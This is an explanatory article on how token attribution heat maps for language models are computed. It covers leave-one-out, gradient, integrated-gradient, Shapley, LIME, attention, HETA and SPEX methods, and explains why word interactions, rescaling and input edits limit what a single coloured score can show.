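# Token importance in context and the limits of static attribution heat maps

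## What is a token heat map, and where do its colours come from?

A token heat map colours each token in a text according to an estimate of how much it influenced a language model's output. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that the model processes and generates. A short common word is usually one token, while a rare surname may take three or four. The estimate for each token is called its attribution score. Researchers draw these maps mostly to debug a model, and sometimes to explain a single decision to a person who has to act on it.

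Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give an early example in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. They trained a network to sort questions by the kind of answer they call for, such as a number, a date, or a yes or no. They printed each question with tokens that supported the predicted class in red, tokens that counted against it in blue, and neutral ones in grey. As expected, "how many" came out as a sign that the question wants a number. More surprisingly, and usefully for a developer, the token "charles" in a question about the basketball player Charles Oakley came out as a sign of a yes/no question.

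A score always refers to a target, the output that someone wants to explain. For the question sorter, the obvious target is the probability of the class it picked. For a language model that writes text, the target could be the next token, a later token, or a whole passage. *ABLE* (2026), a method that represents language models by their attribution scores, uses multiple-choice questions and takes the log-probability of each answer option as a separate target. A question with four options therefore has four scores for every token, which produce four heat maps for the same model. A token that raises the log-probability of option A may well lower that of option B.

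Each of these maps is a local explanation. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define local methods as those that explain a model's prediction f(x) from a single input x. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that a feature that is important to a model overall may be unimportant in a particular case, and vice versa.

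### Removing one token

The simplest score comes from deleting a token and running the model again. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, write this leave-one-out score as

g(x_i | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x without x_i)

Here x is the whole input, x_i is its i-th token, y is the target, and f is the probability that the model gives to y. In an invented example, a classifier gives the label "positive" a probability of 0.90 for the review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb". Removing "superb" lowers the probability to 0.55, so "superb" scores 0.35. Removing "thin" raises it to 0.96, so "thin" scores −0.06. A score is positive if the token raised the target's probability and negative if the token lowered it.

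Both terms on the right of the formula contain every other token, so the score is the difference that "superb" makes to this review, given the words around it, and not a measure of "superb" by itself. Changing another word can change both probabilities and the gap between them.

The method is slow for long documents because a text of n tokens needs n extra runs of the model. Deleting a word also leaves a gap in the sentence, and sentences like that may be rare in the training data, so part of the drop may come from the sentence being odd rather than from the loss of the word. For that reason, some methods replace the word with a plausible alternative.

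### Other ways to compute a score

Gradient scores avoid the extra runs. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding, and calculus gives the slope of the output with respect to each number. Multiplying each slope by its number and adding the products approximates how far the output would drop if the embedding shrank to zero. One forward pass and one backward pass through the model score all tokens at once, which is one reason *ABLE* uses this version (gradient × input) on large language models. A cruder version uses only the size of the slope and ignores its sign. Both versions assume that the slope at the actual input is a good guide to the token's whole effect, but often it isn't. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives a one-variable example, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Going from x = 0 to x = 1 raises the output by 0.993, nearly as far as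 it can rise, but the curve is almost flat at x = 1, so both versions give the feature a score of only 0.034.

Integrated gradients repair this by measuring the slope at many points along the way. Sundararajan and colleagues start from a baseline x′, a neutral input with which they compare the real one, and move to the real input x in a straight line, adding up slopes as they go:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

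F is the model's output, and α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real input). For the flat curve above, the integral recovers the full 0.993. The token scores add up to the output on the real input minus the output on the baseline, so developers can use this difference to check their arithmetic. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually gave a total within 5% of the correct one, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model.

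The scores depend on the choice of baseline. For text they used an embedding of all zeros, which corresponds to no word. They admit that this is not a valid input, but defend it because training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, lists other candidates, including padding tokens, mask tokens, an average embedding and random text. A score against padding estimates the token's effect compared with roughly no content, while a score against the average embedding estimates its effect compared with a typical word. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which a zero baseline and a mean baseline could give most features opposite signs, for the same model and the same input. They don't count this as a failure of the method, so long as the researcher states the baseline and does not present the result as the only possible one. That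 seems right, but it makes an integrated-gradients map nearly impossible to interpret without a stated baseline.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Start with no tokens, add them one at a time until the input is complete, and note how much the output changes when token i arrives. The change depends on which tokens came before it, so the method averages over all possible orders:

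φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

S runs over every set of tokens that leaves out i, v(S) is the model's output when only the tokens in S are present, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those tokens come before i. In a text of 20 tokens there are more than 500,000 such sets for each token, so programs work from a sample. Most models cannot run on an input with parts missing, so Lundberg and Lee average the output over possible fillings of the gaps. To keep the computation manageable, they allow the fillings to be treated as independent of the remaining tokens. Words in a sentence are not independent, so the average then includes some texts nobody would write.

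LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many copies of the input, deletes a random selection of words from each, and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, with one coefficient per word, and copies closer to the original count for more in the fit. The coefficients are the scores. In the original version, the user also sets a maximum number of words for the explanation, and the rest get no colour, though they may still have affected the output. LIME assumes that the model behaves roughly like a weighted sum near this input. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that where this assumption fails, there may be no faithful explanation of this form. They considered the method fairly robust to the randomness of the copies, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the fitting of a LIME explanation as a source of uncertainty that users should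 not overlook.

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, computes attention weights every time it runs, so using them for a heat map takes little extra computation. The model updates its representation of each token by mixing in information from earlier tokens, and an attention weight is the share that one earlier token gets in one such mix. This happens many times, in parallel and in successive layers, so anyone who draws a heat map from attention first has to choose a layer or an average. After a few layers, the information at each position is already a blend of many tokens. Attention rollout, which Bau Lab covers, tries to undo the blending by multiplying the weights through from layer to layer. The weights are never negative, so they cannot mark a token that worked against the target, and they are the same whichever output word one wants to explain. Reading them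 as attribution scores assumes that tokens with larger shares have more influence. Sarpong and Commey call attention a partial attribution at best, and researchers still disagree about how far it explains a model's output.

A toy case from Sundararajan and colleagues makes the differences between these definitions easier to see. Take a model with two inputs, a and b, whose output is the smaller of the two. Let a = 1 and b = 3, with a baseline of zero for both. The output is 1, and the methods divide it like this:

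| Method | Score of a | Score of b |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out (set one input to zero) | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient × input | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME (fitted to all four combinations) | 0.5 to 1 | same as a |

The rows for integrated gradients and Shapley values come from Sundararajan and colleagues, and the others follow from the definitions. The slope for b is zero because raising b a little doesn't change the output, while its leave-one-out score is 1 because removing b eliminates the output. The LIME figure depends on how sharply the fit reduces the weight of altered copies. Although Sundararajan and colleagues were proposing integrated gradients, they wrote that preferring one answer over the other "seems somewhat subjective". All the rows are correct, but the methods measure different things, and a heat map would show all of them in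 the same red.

An attribution graph, unlike a token heat map, shows the internal features through which the input influences the output for one prompt. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) presents these graphs as only a partial view of the steps inside the model.

### From scores to colours

Scores can fall in any range, but a screen has a fixed range of shades, so the program that draws the map has to rescale them. It usually divides every score by the largest one in the text. For example, three tokens in one text might have leave-one-out scores of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.004, and three tokens in another might have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.12. Both sets become 1, 0.5 and 0.2, so the two maps look identical. Yet removing the darkest token changes the probability of the target by two percentage points in the first text and by sixty in the second. The colours may therefore not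 show the absolute size of an effect, and a map of a text in which no single token mattered much can look as vivid as any other.

Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, ran into this problem with pictures of barley kernels. When they plotted each heat map separately, the strongest spot in every picture got the same shade, even where the underlying values differed drastically. They fixed this by using one scale for the whole set of pictures, with its top at the 99th percentile of the values rather than the maximum, so that a single extreme value would not leave everything else pale. The drawback is that all values above that point look alike. The method doesn't rely on anything specific to images, so it would also work for text.

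Other kinds of rescaling lose more information. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods for image models, takes the absolute value of every score, then rescales each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest 1. This is reasonable for comparing where different methods place relevance when their raw scores are on vastly different scales, but it hides useful information from someone reading a text. "Thin", which worked against the label "positive" in the invented review, would get the same hue as a word that supported it. In the set 0.6, 0.3 and 0.12, the last token would drop to zero and lose its colour, although removing it lowers the target's probability by twelve percentage points.

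### What the finished map leaves out

By the time a heat map reaches a reader, somebody has made at least five choices that the picture itself does not display.

- The input. This means the exact text that the model received, including any instructions in front of it that the printed map crops off.
- The target. A map for the predicted label and a map for the runner-up can colour the same token in opposite ways.
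- The method. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), which describes a tool for exploring language models, offers three of them for the same generated text (plain gradients, integrated gradients and deletion of tokens).
- The baseline, or whatever else stood in for the absent tokens.
- The colour scale, including whether it keeps the sign and whether other maps share it.

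Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for papers that publish attributions. It covers all of these, as well as the number of samples, the random seeds and an estimate of the error. They present it as a proposal, not an adopted standard. Much of it fits in a caption. For the review above, the caption could read: "Leave-one-out scores for the label 'positive' (probability 0.90); each token deleted in turn; red supports the label, blue opposes it; full colour = 0.5 in every figure." A reader can use this caption to convert the colours back into approximate numbers.

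### Faithful or merely plausible

Even a perfectly captioned heat map can misrepresent the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties that people often confuse. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects how the model arrived at its output, and plausible to the degree that it convinces people. They describe an imaginary system whose heat maps highlight random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use this system make better decisions because a sensible-looking map accompanies a correct answer, even though the highlighted tokens have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

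A heat map can also look wrong when it accurately shows what the classifier used. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on unseen messages. The explanation for one message was based on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which came from the message headers. These words have nothing to do with atheism, but "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were labelled "Atheism", so there is good reason to think that the classifier had learned to use it. The map looked wrong because the classifier relied on irrelevant words, and a map that highlighted more plausible words would have hidden this fault.

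Asking people whether a map looks right therefore doesn't test its faithfulness, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that such tests should not involve human judgement at all. The common alternative is erasure, which means deleting the highest-scoring tokens to see whether the output changes, or the lowest-scoring ones to see whether it stays the same. Like the leave-one-out score, erasure has the problem that deleting tokens can leave a damaged sentence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers can only measure it through proxies, and the results vary with the task and the model.

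Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or group of similar inputs, rather than whether it is faithful at all. They also say that heat maps assume each part of the input contributes independently of the other parts, an assumption they are careful not to endorse.

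## Why does the same word matter in one sentence and not in another?

Most words' contribution to a text depends on the words around them. "Not" expresses praise or blame only when it negates something, and "superb" adds little to a review that has already called the film excellent. The same token can therefore be dark red in one heat map and white in another, even if both calculations are correct.

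### "Not bad" and "not good"

Take an invented classifier that reads very short reviews and returns the probability that each one is positive:

| Text | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| (no words) | 0.5 |
| not | 0.4 |
| bad | 0.1 |
| good | 0.9 |
| not bad | 0.8 |
| not good | 0.2 |

A word's leave-one-out score is the drop in the predicted probability of a positive review when the word is removed. Removing "not" from "not bad" lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.1, so "not" scores +0.7. Removing it from "not good" raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.9, so "not" scores −0.7. A heat map would color "not" deep red in one review and deep blue in the other.

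A word's Shapley value here is its average effect over the two orders in which the words can be added. In "not bad", adding "not" first lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.4, a change of −0.1. Adding it after "bad" raises the probability by 0.7, so the average is +0.3. In "not good", the two changes are −0.1 and −0.7, so the average is −0.4.

| Word | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
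| "not" in "not bad" | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| "bad" in "not bad" | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| "not" in "not good" | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| "good" in "not good" | −0.2 | +0.1 |

The Shapley value of "bad" is zero because it averages two opposite effects. The word lowers the probability by 0.4 by itself and raises it by 0.4 after "not". On the map "bad" would be white, like a word that the classifier had ignored, even though replacing it with "good" would lower the probability from 0.8 to 0.2.

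No single score for "not" can be right in both reviews, because it would have to equal both +0.7 and −0.7. A compromise of zero would be wrong by 0.7 each time. More computation wouldn't help, because there is no sampling error to reduce. Ribeiro and colleagues later used a similar pair of phrases to argue for rules instead of scores.

### The part that belongs to neither word

What the separate effects leave out is the interaction. For two tokens a and b, with v for the model's output when only the listed tokens are present, it is

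I(a, b) = v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(no words)

For "not bad" this gives 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.5 = +0.8. For "not good" it gives 0.2 − 0.4 − 0.9 + 0.5 = −0.6. With the interaction included, the terms add up exactly to the probability. For "not bad", the starting value of 0.5, minus 0.1 for "not", minus 0.4 for "bad", plus 0.8 for the pair, makes 0.8. The score for "not" is −0.1 in both reviews, and the pair terms contain everything that changes in its effect. So "not" can have a fixed score, but only if the pair's score appears next to it.

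The Shapley value splits the pair's share equally between the two words, so "not" gets −0.1 + 0.4 = +0.3 and "bad" gets −0.4 + 0.4 = 0. Leave-one-out gives the full share to each word, because removing either one also removes the pair's effect. Its scores for "not bad" therefore add up to 1.1, although the two words together raised the probability by only 0.3.

The interaction between two words can depend on a third. For example, "not bad" is praise, but adding "only" makes it "not only bad", the start of a complaint. Some methods average a pair's interaction over the presence and absence of the other words, while others score groups of three or more words separately.

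Some interactions also come from the scale used to measure the output. Suppose that each of two words multiplies the odds of "positive" by nine. Either word alone raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, but the two together raise it only to 0.988, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Their interaction is −0.31 in probability but zero in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds, which has no ceiling). The reversal of "not" does not come from the scale, because its leave-one-out scores still have opposite signs in log-odds, at about +3.6 and −3.6.

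### Two words that carry the same information

Redundancy makes important words look unimportant. In a second invented example, a review contains both "excellent" and "superb". The model gives the review a 0.9 probability of being positive with either word or both, and 0.5 with neither. Removing just one word changes nothing because the other is still there, so both have a leave-one-out score of 0. A map of those scores would be blank, even though the review is positive only because of these two words.

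In the Shapley calculation, whichever word is added first raises the probability by 0.4 and the second adds nothing, so each gets 0.2. The interaction is 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.5 = −0.4. With ten such words instead of two, each Shapley value would be 0.04, so the map would shade each word more lightly even though there was more evidence.

Both sets of scores are correct, and which one to use depends on the question. An editor who wants to know whether cutting "superb" would change the verdict needs the leave-one-out score, which is zero. Someone who wants to divide the rise of 0.4 fairly among the words that produced it needs the Shapley value. An auditor who wants to know whether a screening model responds to an applicant's sex needs a third test. If the application contains both "Mrs" and "she", the auditor needs to remove both words together, along with any others that give the same clue,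 because the model could respond to sex even if removing either word alone barely changes its score. In the "excellent" and "superb" review, removing both words lowers the score by 0.4.

### The same point in calculus

Gradient scores depend on context too, for a reason that takes only a little algebra. Let n go from 0 to 1 as "not" goes from absent to present, and let b do the same for "bad". One formula then reproduces all four probabilities:

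F(n, b) = 0.5 − 0.1n − 0.4b + 0.8nb

The slope of F with respect to n is −0.1 + 0.8b. It is −0.1 when "bad" is absent and +0.7 when "bad" is present, the same two numbers that went into the Shapley average. The slope changes with b at a rate of 0.8. This is the mixed second derivative, ∂²F/∂n∂b, and in this example it equals the interaction.

In general, a small change Δx_j in token j changes the slope for token i by about

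(∂²F / ∂x_i ∂x_j) × Δx_j

If a model were a weighted sum of its inputs, F = c + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, the slope for token i would be w_i in every text, and all the second derivatives would be zero. One list of weights would explain every output. Token i's slope would also not depend on the other tokens if the output were a sum of separate functions, one for each token. This condition is looser because each function can curve, but the mixed derivatives must still all be zero.

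In a transformer, the effect of one token can depend on the others. Each attention step multiplies information from an earlier token by a weight that depends on both that token and the later one. The weights add up to 1, so adding a token leaves a smaller share for the others. The mixed derivative for two token embeddings measures this dependence as a grid of values, one for each pairing of a number from the first embedding with a number from the second. Researchers have to measure how large these values are in a given text, because calculus alone does not determine their size.

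### Curvature folded into one score: HETA

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) includes second derivatives in its token scores. The method explains one generated token at a time in models that produce text from left to right, and it has four steps.

1. Trace attention from each input token to the position of the target, following only paths that end there. Each path also counts for more if the information it carries has large numerical values. The results, rescaled to add up to 1, give every token a gate value M.
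2. Estimate how sharply the log-probability of the target curves when the token's embedding changes. This gives a sensitivity S.
3. Mask the token and compare the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens before and after. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This gives an information score K.
4. Combine the three as M × (0.5 × S + 0.5 × K).

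The second step uses the Hessian, the full table of second derivatives. For a text of 512 tokens with 4,096 numbers per embedding, that table would have about 4.4 trillion entries. HETA instead computes products of the Hessian with lists of numbers, which doesn't require building the table. For each token, it draws a random list of +1s and −1s, computes the product of the Hessian with that list, and adds up the sizes of the resulting numbers. It repeats this a few times and averages the results.

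The main formula keeps only the part of the product that belongs to the same token, so it measures how the slope for "not" changes as "not" changes. The interaction with "bad" is in a different part of the table. In the invented formula above, the second derivative with respect to n alone is zero and the mixed derivative is 0.8. HETA uses log-probabilities, for which the first would not be exactly zero, but it still would not identify "bad" as the partner. Elsewhere in the paper, Pramanik and colleagues define the sensitivity over the token's complete rows of the Hessian, which include its pairings with other tokens, but the method would still add all the pairings into one total.

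HETA still gives each token a single number, which is never negative. "Not" could be equally dark in "not bad" and "not good", and the colour would not show that it makes the first phrase more positive and the second more negative. Redundancy also remains a problem, because masking "excellent" while "superb" is present leaves the probabilities unchanged, so K is zero. Pramanik and colleagues show that their scores approximately add up to the total change in log-probability only when the cross-token terms are small.

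They also argue for curvature using a function that stays at zero until the sum of two inputs passes 2. On the flat stretch, the slope is zero even though a larger change to the inputs would move the output. This is a fair objection to slopes but a weak argument for second derivatives, which are also zero there. Of HETA's three ingredients, only masking makes a change large enough to possibly find the effect.

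HETA did well in its developers' own tests. One test, LongRA, places distracting sentences between related words such as "Japan" and "Tokyo". On this test with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, HETA scored 10.3 on a measure that perturbs the input according to the attribution scores and records how far the output shifts. The best of the nine rivals scored 2.05. On an older measure, which deletes tokens in order of importance, HETA scored 0.60 on the same model and dataset, against 0.59 for the runner-up and 0.52 for integrated gradients. It is hard to draw a general conclusion about faithfulness from these results, because HETA's lead was fivefold on one measure and only 0.01 on the other.

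A third test combined a story passage with a science passage and asked a question that only the science passage answered. Pramanik and colleagues report scores of 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA, higher than every method they compared it with. But the score cannot exceed 1 as they define it, because it is the share of attribution on the relevant words minus the share on the story, and all shares add up to 1. The published numbers must be on some other scale, so at most the ranking is usable.

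Pramanik and colleagues tested HETA's curvature term by replacing the Hessian with squared slopes. The score for deleting important tokens fell from 0.61 to 0.52, and agreement with the labelled answer words fell from 0.89 to 0.81. The time for 1,000 texts fell from 455 seconds to 240. Curvature does seem to improve the results, but it takes a little under twice as long. An approximation that keeps only the main directions of the Hessian took 330 seconds and scored 0.59 and 0.86 on the same two measures, which looks like the better trade-off.

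### Scores for groups of words: SPEX and ProxySPEX

Reporting the pair separately is the more direct remedy. This can be done by deleting each word and each pair, then comparing the effects. A text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs, which is tedious but feasible. Larger groups are harder because there are about 79 million ways to choose up to five words from 100. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, note that earlier methods for scoring interactions could handle only about 20 words or other features because they went through every combination up to a chosen size.

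SPEX goes up to about 1,000. Like LIME, it fits a simpler formula to the model's outputs on masked copies of the input, but this formula has terms for groups of words as well as for single words:

f(m) = Σ_k (−1)^(m·k) F(k)

Here m is a list of ones and zeros that marks which words are present, k marks the words in one group, and m·k is the number of words in that group that are present. The group's coefficient, F(k), is added if m·k is even and subtracted if it is odd. This is a Fourier transform, the same idea that splits a sound into pure tones, applied to words that are either present or absent.

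For the four "not bad" probabilities, the constant term is 0.45, and the coefficients are −0.15 for "not", 0 for "bad" and 0.2 for the pair. When both words are present, the single-word terms change sign and the pair's term does not, so f = 0.45 + 0.15 − 0 + 0.2 = 0.8. Multiplying the pair's coefficient by four recovers the interaction of 0.8, and multiplying the single-word coefficients by −2 recovers the Shapley values of 0.3 and 0.

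A 100-word text has 2¹⁰⁰ coefficients, far too many to compute. SPEX relies on nearly all of them being close to zero. It chooses masks that sort the coefficients into bins, and since large coefficients are rare, a bin often contains only one of them. Further runs with systematically altered masks make that coefficient change sign in a pattern that identifies the words in its group. This decoding method comes from error-correcting codes, which are used to recover a message from a noisy signal.

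Kang and colleagues use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" to show the benefit of scoring words together. Methods that score single words give positive scores to both "never" and "fails". These scores are technically correct, since masking "never" makes the classifier label the sentence negative. But anyone who assumes that a word's score applies in every sentence would conclude that the model always treats "fails" as positive. SPEX instead reports "never fails" as a pair.

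In a second case, Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, a modified trolley problem. In the familiar version, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and pulling a lever would divert it. In the modified version, the trolley is heading away from them, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model still answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. Shapley values attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". Using SPEX, the researchers found that both occurrences of "trolley", in combination with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards the wrong answer. They take this as a sign that the model may have overfitted to the original puzzle. The combination fits that explanation better than "trolley" alone, but one prompt is weak evidence for it.

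To test the method more broadly, they measured how well the fitted formula predicts the model's output on new masked copies. They used R², the share of the variation that the formula accounts for, where 1 is perfect. In the "not bad" example, the best weighted sum without a pair term predicts 0.6 for "not bad" instead of 0.8, and its R² over the four texts is 0.36. Adding the pair term raises R² to 1. On film reviews and two question-answering datasets, SPEX improved on single-word methods by up to about 20% for long inputs.

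Kang and colleagues call this measure faithfulness, but a random mask hides about half the words on average, so a high R² shows only that the formula predicts the model's output on heavily masked texts.

Each explanation also takes roughly 20,000 model runs for an input of 100 words. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut this to about a tenth by using the fact that when a group of words has a large coefficient, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. They checked this pattern on 20 examples each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. For each large group, they left out one word at a time and looked for the remaining group among the large coefficients. On average, they found it more than 80% of the time.

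ProxySPEX uses this pattern by fitting decision trees to the masked runs. A tree splits first on whether one word is present, then on whether a second is, so it finds a pair through one of its words. In "not bad", the coefficient of "bad" is zero but that of "not" isn't, so a tree could still reach the pair through "not". If both single coefficients were zero, neither word would lead the tree to the pair, and Butler and colleagues confirm in simulations that the method does worse on such patterns. ProxySPEX then extracts the coefficients from the finished trees and keeps the largest. About 200 were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

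The ProxySPEX experiments also give some idea of how much interactions matter in real texts. As the number of masked runs increased, the accuracy of the best weighted sum levelled off because it had no terms for interactions, while the accuracy of ProxySPEX kept rising. Averaged over four datasets, ProxySPEX predicted the outputs about 15% to 25% better than the weighted sum. The largest models tested were versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the size of the gap may be different in frontier models.

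Some earlier methods score larger pieces of text first. Kang and colleagues describe two, by Enouen and colleagues (2023) and Paes and colleagues (2024), that start with paragraphs and then divide them into sentences or words. In the invented review, this approach would give "not bad" a single score, 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3, with no need to split it between the two words. Paragraph scores are also easier to read than thousands of coloured tokens. But Kang and colleagues point out that these methods do not compute interactions explicitly. If the first paragraph contains a condition and the tenth contains the claim it applies to, scoring each paragraph separately misses the connection, just as scoring single words misses the connection between "not" and "bad".

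### What the extra detail costs

For a text of 100 words, the number of model runs grows quickly with the detail of the answer:

| Method | Approximate model runs | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 101 | One score per word |
| Deleting every word and every pair | 5,051 | Scores for words and pairs |
| ProxySPEX | 2,000 | The largest effects of words and groups |
| SPEX | 20,000 | The largest effects of words and groups, usually up to five words |

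The first two figures come from counting, and the others from estimates by Butler and colleagues. With its other settings fixed, SPEX needs only about one and a half times as many runs for a text ten times as long. Both SPEX and ProxySPEX need only the model's outputs, so they can explain a model whose internals are secret, as long as its owner reveals the probabilities. HETA needs the internals and slows down on long texts, taking about 1,230 seconds for 1,000 texts of 2,048 tokens on GPT-J. Splitting the texts into overlapping windows and simplifying the Hessian cut this to 580 seconds, but risks missing links between distant windows.

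Even ProxySPEX takes a lot of computation to run on every answer a busy service produces. But 2,000 runs may be acceptable for one disputed decision, or for a fault a developer is trying to track down. Butler and colleagues found that ProxySPEX was about three to five times faster than SPEX. Time fell less than the number of runs did, because fitting the trees also takes time.

Showing interactions legibly is the harder problem. A heat map can colour a single word, but a pair needs a line between the two words or an entry in a separate list, and a group of four is awkward to draw at all. Two hundred coefficients are far too many for a person to read, though a computer handles them easily. Kang and colleagues admit that working through interactions by hand can be slow, and Butler and colleagues admit that interactions are harder to parse than single-word scores. Both teams call for better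 displays.

The sign of an interaction can also mislead, because a negative interaction can mean either that one word reverses the other or that the two repeat each other. In the invented examples, "not" reverses "good" with an interaction of −0.6, while "excellent" and "superb" repeat each other with an interaction of −0.4. The outputs for each word alone and for both together would distinguish the two cases, so a usable display should print them next to the interaction. Most readers probably can't take in much more than an ordinary heat map with the two or three largest interactions and their outputs listed underneath.

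## How far do the scores move when the input changes slightly?

Because a word's score depends on its neighbours, editing one word can change the scores of the others. Only experiments can show how large that change is. Researchers have deleted words, swapped in synonyms, and repeated or shuffled passages. In some results the highest-scoring word becomes the lowest-scoring, and in others the scores hardly change.

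### Deleting the words with the lowest scores

In 2018, Feng and colleagues reversed the usual test by deleting the words that a heat map marks as unimportant. Their procedure, input reduction, scores every word, deletes the lowest-scoring one, rescores the shortened text, and repeats for as long as the model's answer stays the same. The words left should be the ones the answer depends on.

They ran it on three tasks. In SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the model gets a paragraph and a question and picks out the answer in the paragraph. In SNLI, it gets two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In VQA, it answers a question about a picture. They shortened only the question in SQuAD and VQA, and only the second sentence in SNLI. To make the remaining text as short as possible, they let the search remove any of the five lowest-scoring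 words at each step.

The reduced inputs averaged only 2.3 words for SQuAD and VQA, and 1.5 for SNLI. "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", and the model's confidence in the correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. To test whether people could still do the tasks, Feng and colleagues took 200 examples per task that the model had got right and showed the full inputs to one group of crowd workers and the reduced inputs to another.

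| Task | Human accuracy, full input (%) | Human accuracy, reduced input (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (with credit for partly correct answers) | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| SNLI, first sentence implies the second | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| SNLI, neither | 55.4 | 52.7 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 |

The model gave the same answers, as the procedure requires. Workers asked to choose between a reduced example and a randomly shortened one split almost evenly. Feng and colleagues conclude that the reduced examples lack the information to support any label. That conclusion is a little too strong for SNLI, where workers averaged 47% over the three labels and guessing would give 33%. It fits the SQuAD result much better.

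### From most important to least important in one step

The best-known example of a shifting heat map comes from a SQuAD question, "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" The question's source passage describes a contest in which QuickBooks, a software brand, paid for a coffee company's commercial. The procedure first deleted "contest". Among the remaining words, "advertisement" had the highest leave-one-out score and "QuickBooks" had the lowest. After the procedure deleted "QuickBooks", "advertisement" fell from the highest score to the lowest and was deleted next.

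The model's score for "QuickBooks" was negligible, but most people would call it one of the more informative words in the question. The example shows that deleting a word with a negligible score can rearrange the rest of the map, but not that an edit that looks trivial to people can do the same.

Feng and colleagues call this second-order sensitivity. A model has high first-order sensitivity to a word if changing the word changes the output, and high second-order sensitivity if changing it changes the explanation. The two differ in the review that contains both "excellent" and "superb", where deleting "superb" leaves the probability unchanged but raises the score of "excellent" from 0 to 0.4. In calculus terms, the slope for "superb" is flat, but the mixed derivative for the two words is large. A pale word on a heat map may be unimportant to the output and still determine the colours of the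 words around it.

Feng and colleagues illustrate the shift with only this question and give no average over the dataset, so "advertisement" may be a typical case or an extreme one.

Feng and colleagues attribute the nonsensical leftovers to overconfidence. Training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the right answer on ordinary sentences, but doesn't teach it to be unsure about fragments. Another SQuAD paragraph names the practice grounds of two football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos. Given "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the procedure deleted "Broncos" first. The question then no longer identified the team, but the model's confidence stayed near 0.9 until only "Where did practice Super?" was left, and fell to about 0.45 only when "Where" was deleted too. Feng and colleagues see this as a fault in the model, not the heat map. A leave-one-out map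 of the original question would correctly leave "Broncos" pale, because this model was ignoring the word.

To test whether overconfidence was responsible, they trained the models further, rewarding them for being uncertain about reduced inputs. Accuracy on normal inputs barely changed. The average reduced SQuAD question grew from 2.3 words to 5.0, and human accuracy on these questions rose from 31.7% to 51.6%. In one example, the reduced question changed from "did" to "spend Astor money on?" Training on randomly shortened inputs brought no such gain. This is good evidence that overconfidence produces nonsensical reduced questions. It is much weaker evidence that overconfidence also makes the heat map shift, because the experiment tracked which words survived but not how far their scores moved.

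### What newer models do when words go missing

All of these models predate large language models, and later researchers have repeated only part of the work. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) prunes ordinary text prompts for language models. The models often continued a prompt in the same way after several tokens were removed. The easiest tokens to prune were common function words and punctuation marks, which is less alarming than a model dropping "Broncos" first. The last token of the prompt mattered most.

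*FrugalPrompt* (2025) removes tokens with low attribution scores to save computation. Removing 20% of them preserved the performance of most models on four tasks. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) removes more, from prompts that contain several worked examples before the question. On average, it could remove 65.3% of the characters without changing what the output asserted. The figure was 85.8% for Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and 51.7% for a Llama model with 8 billion. The paper attributes the difference mainly to size, but the figure for a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters was only 44.1%, lower than for the smaller Llama.

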